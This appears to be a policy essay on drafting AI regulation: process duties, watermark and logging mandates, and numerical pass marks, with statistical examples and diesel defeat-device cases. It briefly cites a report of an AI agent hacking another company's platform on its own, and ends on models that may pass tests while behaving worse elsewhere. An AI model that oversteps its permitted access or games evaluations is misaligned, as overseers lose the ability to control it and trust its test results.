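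Coglianese and Crum also concede that firms may produce the required plans without managing any risk. They want regulators or outside auditors to check firms' work, so their preferred approach still requires a capable regulator.

### Can firms foresee the risks?

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, argue that process rules can also fit AI badly. They call the EU's AI Act over-inclusive because it fixes detailed procedures that may suit credit scoring in a bank but not content moderation on a platform. They also call it under-inclusive because its strictest duties do not cover risks that nobody anticipated in 2024. Their example is a general image generator that produces deepfakes, which does not fit neatly into the Act's high-risk categories. They also warn that compliance can become a formality. An official can confirm that a company ran a test and filed a report,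 but how much these steps improve safety depends on how well the legislature chose them.

The best reply is that these faults come from a detailed list of steps, which a process-based duty does not need. Coglianese and Lazer made the same complaint about prescribed technologies and uniform limits, which can demand too much of some firms and too little of others. A process rule has the same defect if it dictates every step. A broad duty on developers to find and manage their own risks could have covered deepfakes without an amendment. But a broad duty is harder to enforce, because neither the firm nor the inspector may know what counts as enough.

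Reed and colleagues have a deeper objection, which a broader duty would not answer. They argue that firms cannot plan for what they cannot foresee, and that AI agents may do things nobody expected because they choose their own means to a goal. They cite a July 2026 news report that an OpenAI agent had hacked another company's platform by itself.

Existing knowledge of these risks is also scattered. The developer knows some of the model's flaws but not how a particular bank will use it, and the bank doesn't know about those flaws. With so much unknown, they write, devising safeguards is "largely a matter of informed guesswork". Firms may even prefer not to know about the risks, since careful monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can use against them.

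This objection undermines Coglianese and Lazer's assumption that firms can usually find out how to prevent harm more cheaply than the government can. But it doesn't favor another type of obligation, because if the developer and the bank cannot foresee what an agent will do, a regulator is unlikely to know which method to prescribe or which result to test. Reed and colleagues retain process-based duties, concluding that regulators may have to rely on firms to devise their own safeguards. They also want companies to share more information along the supply chain and regulators to monitor AI systems while they are running.

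One proposed performance standard is that an AI system should do at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Where measurements exist, as in the analysis of medical scans, the regulator could set a minimum score. Elsewhere, professionals would judge the AI as they judge one another.

Experienced counsellors could compare the chatbot's replies with what a competent colleague would have said. This standard is less useful for biological weapons. Scientists could agree that a responsible colleague would have refused a particular request, but a regulator could not work out from this how many failures to refuse the public should tolerate across many millions of conversations.

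### A number for acceptable risk

Some researchers want to answer that question with a numerical limit on risk, but developers' safety frameworks rarely contain one. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains, developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds are a proxy for risk and do not specify how likely or severe a harm would be. Many developers also judge a model by the risk it adds to a baseline, but they choose different baselines. The same model might seem to add little risk compared with rival models already on sale, but a lot compared with having no AI.

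*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% on whether it expressed its risk tolerance fully in numbers. The developer described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but gave no probability for any specific risk. Vague wording also makes enforcement difficult. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for significant help with making a biological weapon, identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Two officials could examine the same test results and disagree about whether the help was meaningful.

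*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing limits for misuse on expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If a model adds a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill 100,000 people, the expected harm is ten deaths a year. To estimate this, the paper breaks a hazard into scenarios and separates the harm that would happen without AI from the harm that AI adds. It then uses indicators such as benchmark scores to estimate how much a particular model adds. A regulator could set the same limit on this estimate for every developer. This would be a performance-based obligation with a calculated proxy.

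The main objection is that the calculation may be unreliable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions or involve great uncertainty. Suppose one expert puts the added chance of the attack at 1 in 1,000 a year and another puts it at 1 in a million. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year on the first estimate and one death every ten years on the second. If the legal limit were ten deaths a year, the developer would be in breach on the first estimate and well within the law on the second. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* itself found the evidence on biological risks too thin to support a quantitative floor.

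Supporters of limits can reply that a developer that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, even if it has not written down a number. Requiring an estimate would at least expose the assumptions behind that decision. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges the uncertainty but encourages the use of risk thresholds, partly because capability tests do not necessarily replace estimates of risk.

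That is a good argument for a process-based duty on developers to produce and defend an estimate, but a weaker one for penalising them when the estimate exceeds a limit, at least for biological weapons. The case for a binding limit is stronger where incidents are common enough to check the estimates against experience. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* allows for both, since it aims to propose either a limit or a procedure for deriving one.

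### Approval before release

A government could also forbid developers to release a frontier model until a regulator has approved it. Such a rule would still rely on the three types of obligation, because the law must specify what the regulator examines, which might be particular safeguards, a test result or a sound risk assessment. The developer would have to satisfy the regulator before release, whereas without an approval rule the regulator has to find a reason to intervene. The developer would therefore bear the consequences of any delay or doubt.

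The case for approval is strongest where harm would be irreversible. A fine cannot undo a biological attack, and a developer cannot take back model weights it has published. Coglianese and Lazer give another reason in their discussion of whether governments should approve firms' safety plans in advance. If the criteria for a good plan are vague, early involvement lets the regulator say what it will accept before the firm acts and makes it harder for firms to treat planning as a formality.

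They also warn that approving plans in advance takes more of a regulator's resources. Canada approved fish processors' safety plans in advance, but the FDA, which had fewer resources relative to the number of plants it oversaw, checked plans only afterwards. This objection is less serious for frontier AI because a regulator would oversee few developers.

Expertise is a bigger obstacle. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for serious consideration of an approval system for frontier AI, but says significant groundwork must come first. It recommends three steps to take as soon as practicable and four more before approval rules apply to frontier models. It also mentions that the FDA has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Those approvals show that a regulator can review AI products in advance, but a medical device has a stated medical use, while a general-purpose model may have thousands.

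Opponents can also argue that requiring approval does not settle how safe a model must be. Without an agreed standard for biological risk, an official may approve everything to avoid blocking useful products, or refuse everything to avoid blame. Supporters can answer that the developer has no agreed standard either, and that an official at least does not profit from the release. On that view, approval is worth the delay for the few hazards that could cause irreversible harm, even if the official judges imperfectly. Approval is hard to justify for a model's ordinary mistakes, which a developer can correct after release.

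### Rapid change affects all three types

Coglianese and Lazer's second question is whether firms stay alike over time, which matters more for AI than how alike they are to each other. A prescribed safeguard may stop working when attackers learn to get around it. A test can also go out of date. Questions that only the most dangerous models could answer last year may be easy for every new model this year, so the score no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. Changing technology is therefore a reason to doubt performance-based duties as well as technology-based ones.

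Coglianese and Crum claim that process-based regulation can prevent this kind of decay. That is true of the law's wording, since "identify and manage your risks" does not mention any technology that could become obsolete. But a firm's plan can become outdated because it covers particular technologies and risks. A developer might write a plan in January for a chatbot that only answers questions. If by September the same product can send emails and make payments, the plan does not cover the new dangers, even though the developer may still be following all of it.

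The advantage of a process-based obligation is that the developer can revise its plan in days, while a legislature may need years to amend a statute. This speed is useful only if the law requires a new plan when the product changes and the regulator can review that plan promptly.

US meat inspection shows what can happen when regulators can't review firms' plans quickly. In 2002, officials in the two largest inspection offices said that reviewing all the plans under their jurisdiction could take up to five more years. Coglianese and Lazer suggested that firms might have to keep their old plans until the government could review new ones, or might change their plans and operate for years before anyone checked them.

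## Prescribing a technology or method

A drafter who chooses a technology-based obligation must name the hazard, show that the method reduces it, and describe the method precisely enough for an inspector to recognise it. The drafter must also decide whether developers may use an equivalent, and when somebody will review the choice. Most of the evidence on how this works for AI comes from the EU's duty to mark AI-generated content. The same questions apply to security controls for model weights and to automatic logging, but there is less evidence on them.

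### Which deception can a mark prevent?

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark that output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Systems that reach the market on or after 2 August 2026 must comply from the start, while older ones have until 2 December (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

The European Commission describes the hazard as deception and manipulation, but marking AI-generated content addresses only part of it. Marks can help someone who comes across an AI-generated photograph that another person shared carelessly, but they do little against a fraudster, who can choose a system that leaves no marks. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, add that no strong watermark can withstand someone who keeps adapting their attempts to remove it. A drafter should therefore name the narrower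 hazard, which is people not realising that ordinary AI content is AI-generated, and not promise that marking will stop fraud.

The type of mark needed depends on the aim of the rule. China requires watermarks so that officials can trace and supervise AI-generated content, according to *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025). Tracing requires a mark that identifies where the content came from, but a mark that only shows AI made it is enough to guard against deception. The EU requires only this simpler kind. The human rights organisation WITNESS objects that a fuller record of where an item came from and how it changed is optional, although it would be more useful to the public.

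Marks that identify a source also raise privacy concerns. When Anthropic began watermarking its Claude models' output worldwide in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*), some users suspected that the mark secretly identified them. Anthropic says it does not. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, explain that neither side can prove its case because a company could give each customer a different secret key and see which one matches a text, and no outside test could tell whether it was doing so.

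### Two layers and a detector

Article 50(2) requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art, but it does not name a technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code separate from the one for general-purpose models, supplies that detail.

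A company that signs the Code must mark images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs in two ways. It must attach metadata to the file, with a digital signature that shows whether anyone has altered it, and embed an imperceptible watermark in the content. The company must also provide a detector, usually free of charge. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither.

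Text watermarks influence the model's choice of words. Nemecek and colleagues describe SynthID-Text, which Google has used in Gemini since 2024 and on which Anthropic based its own watermark. At each step, the system draws several candidates for the next word from the model's usual probabilities. It scores each candidate using a secret key and the preceding words, then picks one through knockout rounds that favour higher scores. The resulting text reads normally. A detector with the same key recalculates the scores, and an unusually high average over a long passage suggests that the model wrote it.

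This method needs several acceptable words to choose from, but in computer code the next word is often almost fixed. When Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on two publicly downloadable models, detection on code was close to chance. The share of correct code fell by three percentage points on one model and by too little to measure on the other. On prose, the watermark had no more effect than changing the random seed. The Commission's guidelines avoid some of this problem because, according to Stephenson Harwood, they exempt source code, translations, standard editing and short outputs such as captions.

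An inspector can easily establish that an image lacks one of the two layers the Code requires. But the Code also requires "a high level of reliability" and low error rates without giving a figure, so if a detector misses one image in ten, the inspector can't tell from the Code whether that is a breach.

### Present, switched on, working

An inspection can find that a control is present, that it is switched on, or that it works. Each finding needs different evidence.

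| Control | Present | Switched on | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on content | The developer has marking software and a detector | New outputs from the public product carry marks | The detector finds marks after ordinary editing and rarely flags human work |
| Restricted access to weights | The developer has installed the interface | All staff access goes through it | Expert attackers fail to copy the weights |
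| Automatic logs | The system has a logging function | Today's events appear in the log | An investigator can reconstruct an incident from the log |

Signing the Code does not show that a company has the required controls. The news site Indicator reported that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, but only 82 had signed the section for companies that generate content. In August, Indicator and WITNESS looked for detectors at 13 companies and found no dedicated public one at seven. The EU's transition period may have covered some of the seven, but a similar California law already applied to services of their size.

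An inspector who relies on online platforms to detect a mark can wrongly conclude that it is not switched on. In March 2026, Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials, an industry standard for signed metadata, to images from its AI site. But IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, noted that Meta marked them using a different metadata field. Instagram recognised some of these images as AI-generated, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

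The evidence on whether marks work is mixed. In the August test, only one of the six companies with a detector had one that recognised every image from its own tool. Image watermarks can be very durable, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives a figure above 99% for Google's after common edits. It rates text watermarks as weaker and notes that social media platforms routinely remove metadata from uploaded files. Nemecek and colleagues had earlier found that text watermarks largely survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

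False alarms are another problem with detectors. If universities checked five million human-written essays, a detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand could implicate 5,000 honest students. OpenAI cited this kind of concern as a reason for not releasing a text watermark it had built by 2024.

Even a mark that works protects the public only if a platform reads it and shows a label. For the March audit, an Indicator journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. All the platforms except Instagram had improved since an audit in October 2025. Requiring developers to mark content does not make platforms label it, and the Code only encourages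 signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata.

Checking for marks takes little work. The March audit took one journalist a few weeks, and the August one consisted of 243 tests. Signatories must give journalists and regulators free, unlimited use of their detectors. Regulators can also obtain a company's compliance documents and access to its marking systems if they give reasons for the request.

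Checking whether a deployed text watermark works would take much more work. Nemecek and colleagues say it would require matched outputs with and without the watermark, the developer's settings, a detector that gives a score instead of a yes or no, and an agreed set of tests. An audit of the secret keys would also require accredited auditors, who do not yet exist. Outsiders cannot yet verify text watermarks, although *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) argues that a company must be able to show at audit that an independent party can verify its marks.

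### Security controls for model weights

Under a rule like draft 1 of the weight-theft example, the developer would install dedicated storage devices, locks and a restricted interface. An inspector would visit the data centre, compare the devices with the developer's list of copies and check which staff accounts can access the weights.

This inspection depends heavily on the list. The inspector can confirm that every listed copy is on a dedicated device, but a forgotten copy on a research server would not be listed. To find it, the inspector would need network records, staff interviews and a good knowledge of how developers work. No regulator appears to have published the cost of such an inspection. It might take specialists several weeks, which would cost little compared with training a frontier model. Testing whether expert attackers could copy the weights would cost more, and it would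 be a performance test.

Thieves can also learn which defences to expect from a detailed public list of security controls. The legislature could put a general requirement in the statute and let the regulator keep the details confidential, but then the public could not check whether the regulator treats all developers alike.

The same controls may not suit all of a developer's work either. An interface may be enough for staff who run a finished model, while researchers modifying the model may need direct access to it. A rule without an exception would slow their research. If the rule has an exception, the inspector must judge whether each person who uses the exception needs it.

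### Automatic logs

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. This duty, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. A log lets somebody find out later what happened and correct a bad decision, but it does not prevent one, so a drafter who wants to show that logging reduces harm also has to say who will read the logs.

A rule that said only "keep logs" would be too vague to inspect. For a recruitment tool, the rule could require the developer to install software that records the time of each decision, the version of the model, the applicant's data, the score and any change a person made. An inspector could then pick ten rejected applicants and ask for their entries, which might take a day. If there were no entries, logging was probably switched off, and if the entries did not help to explain the rejections, logging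 was on but not working well enough to be useful.

The inspector also has to trust the entries. Buscemi and colleagues include a check that logs are tamper-evident, meaning that any later alteration leaves a trace. They class this check as a control, not a test of how the system behaves. A system could therefore pass the check even if its log leaves out the most important events.

Remote inspection would save travel but is harder to trust. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, note that researchers still consider verifying information about an AI system without direct access to it an open problem. They also cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some types of system, or up to 17% of a system's total expense. These estimates cover firms' costs for the whole Act, so they do not show the cost of logging or inspection.

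Logs can contain personal data, so more logging is not always better. The marking Code lets developers log outputs as an extra way to recognise AI content, but not as a substitute for marking. Developers must restrict the logs to outputs and delete them securely after use.

### Certainty, equal treatment and lock-in

When a rule prescribes a method, developers know what to install. The Commission says that signatories can rely on the Code's measures to demonstrate compliance in every member state. However, this certainty came late, as the Code appeared on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the duty applied, and the Commission's guidelines followed on 20 July. The industry association eco complained in *Transparency Obligations for Artificial Intelligence Commence Amid Regulatory Uncertainty* (2026) that companies had the final guidelines for just 13 days before the duty applied. The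 certainty is also incomplete. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* reports that, in its opinion on the Code, the Commission said following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Treating companies equally may be the more important benefit. After Anthropic announced its watermark, the business press reported that some users were cancelling their subscriptions in protest. A company that marks its text voluntarily risks losing such customers to rivals that don't. If every company has to mark its text, those customers have less reason to leave.

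The main drawbacks are lock-in and a weak incentive to improve. A signatory that replaces its detector must ensure the new one still detects its old marks, so each change of watermark gives the company more to maintain. This protects people who need to check old content but makes switching to a better method more expensive. The Code encourages research into better marks but does not require it, and a developer that satisfies the inspector gains little under the Code by making its watermark twice as durable.

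Critics of rules that prescribe a technology or method often appeal to technological neutrality. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper supported by companies including Amazon and Microsoft, distinguishes three versions of this principle: the law should treat technologies with the same function alike, remain workable as technology changes, and not decide which innovations succeed. The paper draws on all three to recommend that legislation specify results and let firms choose how to achieve them.

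Meyers and colleagues accept that departing from neutrality can be justified when a technology-specific rule is a reasonable proxy for risk, makes the law easier to administer or stops firms from gaming it. They also say a general rule can be harder for small firms, which must work out for themselves what it requires. These points support prescribing marks, because no regulator could easily count how many people AI content deceives. Neutrality is a better argument about where to put the prescription than about whether to have one. The EU put a general requirement in the statute and the two layers in a code, which it can revise more easily.

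### "Or equivalent"

Defenders of technology-based rules say that regulators can avoid lock-in by letting developers use any equivalent method. The marking Code, for example, will in future let signatories use another technique, or a single layer, if they can prove to the authorities that it is at least as robust, reliable, effective and interoperable. The proof must use recognised benchmarks, but until these exist, a company may rely on its own documented tests, which the authorities can review.

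Under the equivalence clause, the regulator again has to make judgements that prescribing a method was supposed to avoid. Suppose a developer proposes a single watermark that survives more editing than the usual two layers but wrongly flags more human work as AI-generated. An official has to decide which edits to test, how many false alarms are too many, and how well the two layers themselves perform.

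The clause can also undermine equal treatment. The Commission says that national authorities will individually assess companies that comply by means other than the Code, so the same watermark might pass in one country and fail in another. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) adds that companies that do not sign may face greater scrutiny. A large developer can afford the tests and lawyers this requires, but a small one will probably install the two layers even if it has a better idea.

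Supporters can point out that the regulator's work is limited, because the developer has to provide the proof and the regulator judges only the few cases in which someone proposes an alternative. But the regulator still needs someone who can tell good proof from bad, and if few developers propose alternatives, most remain stuck with the prescribed technology or method.

A better clause would name the test, the required score, the body that decides and a deadline for its decision. For example (the wording and numbers are invented):

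> A developer may use another method if the AI Office certifies, within 90 days of an application, that in the Annex A test the method's detector finds at least 95% of the developer's images and wrongly flags no more than one in a thousand human-made images.

This wording leaves the official little to judge, but it turns the alternative into a performance-based obligation. A legislature that can write such numbers could apply them to every developer and drop the prescribed method, while one that cannot leaves officials to decide case by case. Delbianco and colleagues suggest a more modest form of proof for text watermarks. It combines a certificate before release, which would not claim that the watermark survives everything, with signed reports from the detector and recalibration once the system is in use.

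A prescribed method also needs a review date, because even a well-chosen method becomes outdated. The Code requires two layers only "so long as no single marking technique" can meet all four legal requirements, but that clause does not specify who decides when one can. A drafter could require the AI Office to publish new detection results by a fixed date each year and then confirm or replace the two-layer rule.

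## Setting a required result and testing for it

A performance-based obligation leaves the method to the firm, so nearly all the drafter's work goes into the result and the test for it. The drafter has to define the harm, choose a proxy measure, set the limit, specify the test and the sample, decide who runs the test, and check whether its results hold in real use.

A performance-based duty would limit how often a chatbot gives self-harm instructions to users who ask for them. It would not prescribe the chatbot's reply, and the developer could choose how to stay within the limit.

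### From a harm to a measure

The harm is injury or death, which a regulator cannot count because it seldom knows what part a chatbot played. It can count how often a chatbot gives usable instructions when asked, and use that share as the proxy measure. The rule has to define "usable" so that two people marking the same answers reach the same count. For example, it must specify whether a warning about the safe dose of a painkiller, which helps most people who read it, qualifies as usable instructions.

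Environmental regulators rely heavily on proxies. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Schaeffer (2025) said that "parametric" monitoring, which tracks conditions that stand in for emissions, is much more common than continuous measurement of emissions. Industry usually opposes continuous measurement as expensive or impractical. Some defendants have argued that disabling a vehicle's onboard diagnostic system cannot be a crime because the system does not measure emissions directly, but three federal courts rejected this argument. An AI law that relies on a proxy needs similar protection, so that a developer who tampers with test records breaks the law regardless of what the records would have shown.

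A proxy can also leave people out. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* describes how early American air bags had to pass a crash test with dummies the size of an average man. The bags inflated at a speed suited to a man of that size, and they killed numerous children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators now require dummies of different sizes. A chatbot test may have the same fault if adults write all the questions, because teenagers ask for things differently.

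An average failure rate is a good measure for accidents but a poor one for deliberate misuse. Suppose each request to a model has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous help. An ordinary user will almost never see it, but someone who sends 10,000 requests has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. Attackers also learn from their attempts and repeat whatever works. A better measure for misuse is how much effort an expert needs to defeat the safeguards, as in the sixty-day attack in draft 2 of the weight-theft example.

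### The limit and the number of trials

Suppose the legislature allows the chatbot one failure in 10,000 requests for self-harm instructions. Critics doubt that anyone can justify such a limit for rare catastrophes, but a tester can at least check whether the chatbot meets this one, because the failure is easy to provoke.

If the chatbot fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence solves for the p that makes this chance 5%, since a higher failure rate would make a run without failures even less likely. The answer is p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the tester can therefore say only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Establishing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

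Software can send 30,000 requests quickly, but somebody has to mark the answers. At one minute each, that is 500 hours of work.

A good product can also easily fail a test that allows no failures. A chatbot that fails once in 20,000 requests is twice as safe as the law requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. The tester could allow one failure, but would then need about 47,000 trials to reach the same confidence.

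The law must also specify whether the developer has to prove compliance or the regulator has to prove a breach. In 30,000 trials, no failures would show that the chatbot meets the limit, and seven or more would show that it does not, each with about 95% confidence. One to six failures would prove neither. A chatbot with three failures would therefore not pass if the developer had to prove compliance, but would stay on the market if the regulator had to prove a breach. If a clause gives only the limit, a court has to decide who bears the burden of proof, which affects the strictness of the rule as much as the limit does.

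A legislature that cannot agree on a limit could require developers to publish their scores on a common test. Coglianese and Crum call this performance disclosure regulation. Buyers could then compare products, but firms might publish false scores or learn to score well without reducing the real problem. Ordinary consumers also struggle to follow the technical reports that developers publish now.

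### China's 90% pass mark

China already has a numerical standard for AI services. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard with the number GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and supports their official filing and registration.

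The standard lists 31 risks. They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism, discriminating on grounds such as sex or age, disclosing trade secrets and violating privacy. Much of this is censorship, and a pass mark can enforce censorship as easily as safety. The main numbers are these:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
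| Model's answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data of each kind | 98% acceptable |

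The two refusal tests are well designed, because a model that passed the first by refusing everything would fail the second. The standard sets no numerical threshold for accuracy or reliability. The assessor checks only that the provider has technical measures to improve them, which is closer to a process-based duty.

Sampling error matters most for services near the pass mark. Suppose 89% of a service's answers are acceptable, so that it should fail. In a random sample of 1,000, the expected number of acceptable answers is 890, with a standard deviation of about 10. Getting 900 or more takes only moderate luck, and the service passes about one time in six. Luck can also fail a service that should pass:

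| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing if 900 in 1,000 are enough | Chance of passing if the test requires 916 |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | Below 0.1% |
| 89% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 53% | 5% |
| 91% | 88% | 27% |
| 93% | Above 99% | 96% |

A regulator who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90% would have to require about 916 acceptable answers. A provider would then need a true rate of about 93% to be fairly sure of passing.

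These figures assume the questions are drawn from a very large pool, but the standard requires a bank of only 2,000. If the assessor drew 1,000 different questions from that bank, and the model always answered a given question the same way, the 89% service would pass about one time in eleven. But the result would then describe only how the model handles those 2,000 questions.

The second sample, which software judges, could make the test much stricter. If the samples were independent and the software were as strict as the human markers, the 89% service would pass both checks only about once in 35 attempts. But if the software missed a third of the bad answers, the service would pass the software check almost every time, and the result would depend almost entirely on the human check.

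Repeat attempts help a weak service more. The assessment method doesn't limit them. With a fresh sample each time, five attempts at the human check would give the 89% service about a 60% chance of passing at least once. A drafter should limit the number of attempts or count the results of all attempts together.

Using a single pass mark for 31 risks is a bigger weakness than sampling error. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. A risk with 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 would supply about 25 of the 1,000 in the sample. A model that gave a forbidden answer to all 25 and no others would still score 97.5%. Even a perfect score on those 25 questions would establish only that the failure rate for that risk is below about 11%. If one risk is much more serious than the others, it needs its own sample and pass mark.

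The standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risk questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is sensible engineering, but the assessment method does not require the official questions to differ from the ones the provider trained on. The official bank must change at least once a month, which helps only if the new questions differ in substance.

The number of services that have failed does not appear to be public. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard into English, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

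### When the test differs from real use

The 3/n rule and the pass-mark calculation apply to real use only if the requests in the test resemble a random sample of real requests.

Suppose a chatbot never gives self-harm instructions in reply to a single question, but in long conversations it gives them once in every 100 requests. If 5% of real requests come in long conversations, the overall failure rate is 1 in 2,000, or five times the limit. A test of single questions would find no failures in 30,000 trials, or in 30 million. More trials make the estimate of the single-question failure rate more precise, but the limit applies to the overall rate.

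The trials must also be independent. A tester might write 100 questions and reword each one 300 times to reach 30,000. If a model that handles one version safely tends to handle the others safely too, the test provides little more information than 100 trials, and finding no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

The test in China's standard may overstate or understate how often users see forbidden answers. Its questions concentrate on forbidden subjects, so a score of 90% does not mean that one ordinary answer in ten is forbidden. The standard also defines a model's content as its raw output, before any filter, so users may see fewer bad answers than the test finds. But the score does not measure how the model handles subjects missing from the question bank.

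### Counting crashes

Performance rules work better for automated driving because the task is narrower and its failures are easier to see. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that steer and brake for themselves in a motorway lane. It requires the automated car to avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in ahead if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time left before impact is more than v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the closing speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), that is about 1.2 seconds. The carmaker chooses the sensors and software, and a tester can repeat the manoeuvre on a track and check whether the cars collide.

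Lawmakers can also compare automated cars with human drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The human baseline comes from crash records, and since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

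Even so, deaths are too rare to measure quickly. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so the same fleet could demonstrate an injury rate no higher than the American one in about two months. A regulator can use injuries as an early proxy for deaths, as long as it keeps checking that the two rates rise and fall together. It must also decide when a software update changes the car so much that miles driven before the update no longer count as evidence.

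General-purpose chatbots have no agreed unit like the mile and no equivalent of the crash report. Harm may happen days after a conversation, somewhere nobody knows the conversation took place. A regulator can test a chatbot more cheaply than a car, but is much less likely to learn from real outcomes whether the test was good.

### How diesel engines passed their tests

In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash describe two cases in which diesel engines passed an official test but then polluted far more on the road.

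In the 1990s, American truck engines had to meet a limit on nitrogen oxides, gases that help form smog. *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) describes a 20-minute laboratory test that averaged emissions across more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines met the limit in this test, but after some time on the road, their onboard computers allegedly changed settings to make the engines more responsive and save fuel, and highway emissions rose to as much as three times the limit.

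The manufacturers had a commercial reason to do this. *EPA's Regulation of Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2004) explains that controlling emissions generally worsens a truck's fuel economy, which customers care about. The paper argues that because manufacturers design engines after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announces its requirements, market pressure leads them to favour what customers want over what the agency wants. Chatbot developers face similar pressure, since a model that refuses more dangerous requests may also refuse more harmless ones and annoy its users.

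The EPA discovered the problem in 1997 when it tested one of the engines. Seven companies with 95% of the market had sold an estimated 1.3 million affected engines. In 1998 alone, the excess emissions from these engines equalled the emissions of 65 million cars. Coglianese and Nash report that this pollution may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The companies agreed to spend more than $1 billion, including $83.4 million in civil penalties.

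The engine manufacturers did not admit to cheating. DieselNet quotes a Caterpillar vice president who insisted that the company's engines had always complied with the law. The Independent Institute argued that the manufacturers had followed what the EPA dictated, though not its unwritten aim. The law already banned "defeat devices", but the two sides disagreed about whether the engine settings counted, and they settled before a court could decide. A drafter can prevent some of these disputes by stating in the law that the limit applies in normal use as well as in the test.

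Volkswagen's case was less open to dispute. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company's software detected when a car was undergoing an official test and turned on the full emission controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the limit. The company sold about 590,000 affected vehicles in the United States and continued the deception for nearly seven years.

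Volkswagen's use of defeat devices came to light because a small non-profit, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), paid a university researcher to test two of the company's cars on the road, as The Regulatory Review recounts. The ICCT worked with researchers at West Virginia University, and their results led the EPA and the California Air Resources Board to investigate. The Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that Volkswagen admitted to the devices in September 2015, after the two agencies demanded an explanation.

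*A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017) traces the truck-engine case and a 1995 case against General Motors to EPA research tests rather than the approval test. In the General Motors case, half a million Cadillacs emitted more carbon monoxide when the climate control was on.

A legislature cannot learn from such cases how often firms evade performance standards, because honest compliance attracts no investigation. *The Law of the Test*, Coglianese and Nash's full study of diesel regulation, notes that scholars had hardly examined how these standards work in practice. The cases do show that an entire industry can pass a test for years without achieving the result the test was meant to ensure.

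### Models that recognise a test

AI developers can repeat the truck-engine problem by accident. If they train a model on questions like those in the official test, it may do well on the test and badly elsewhere.

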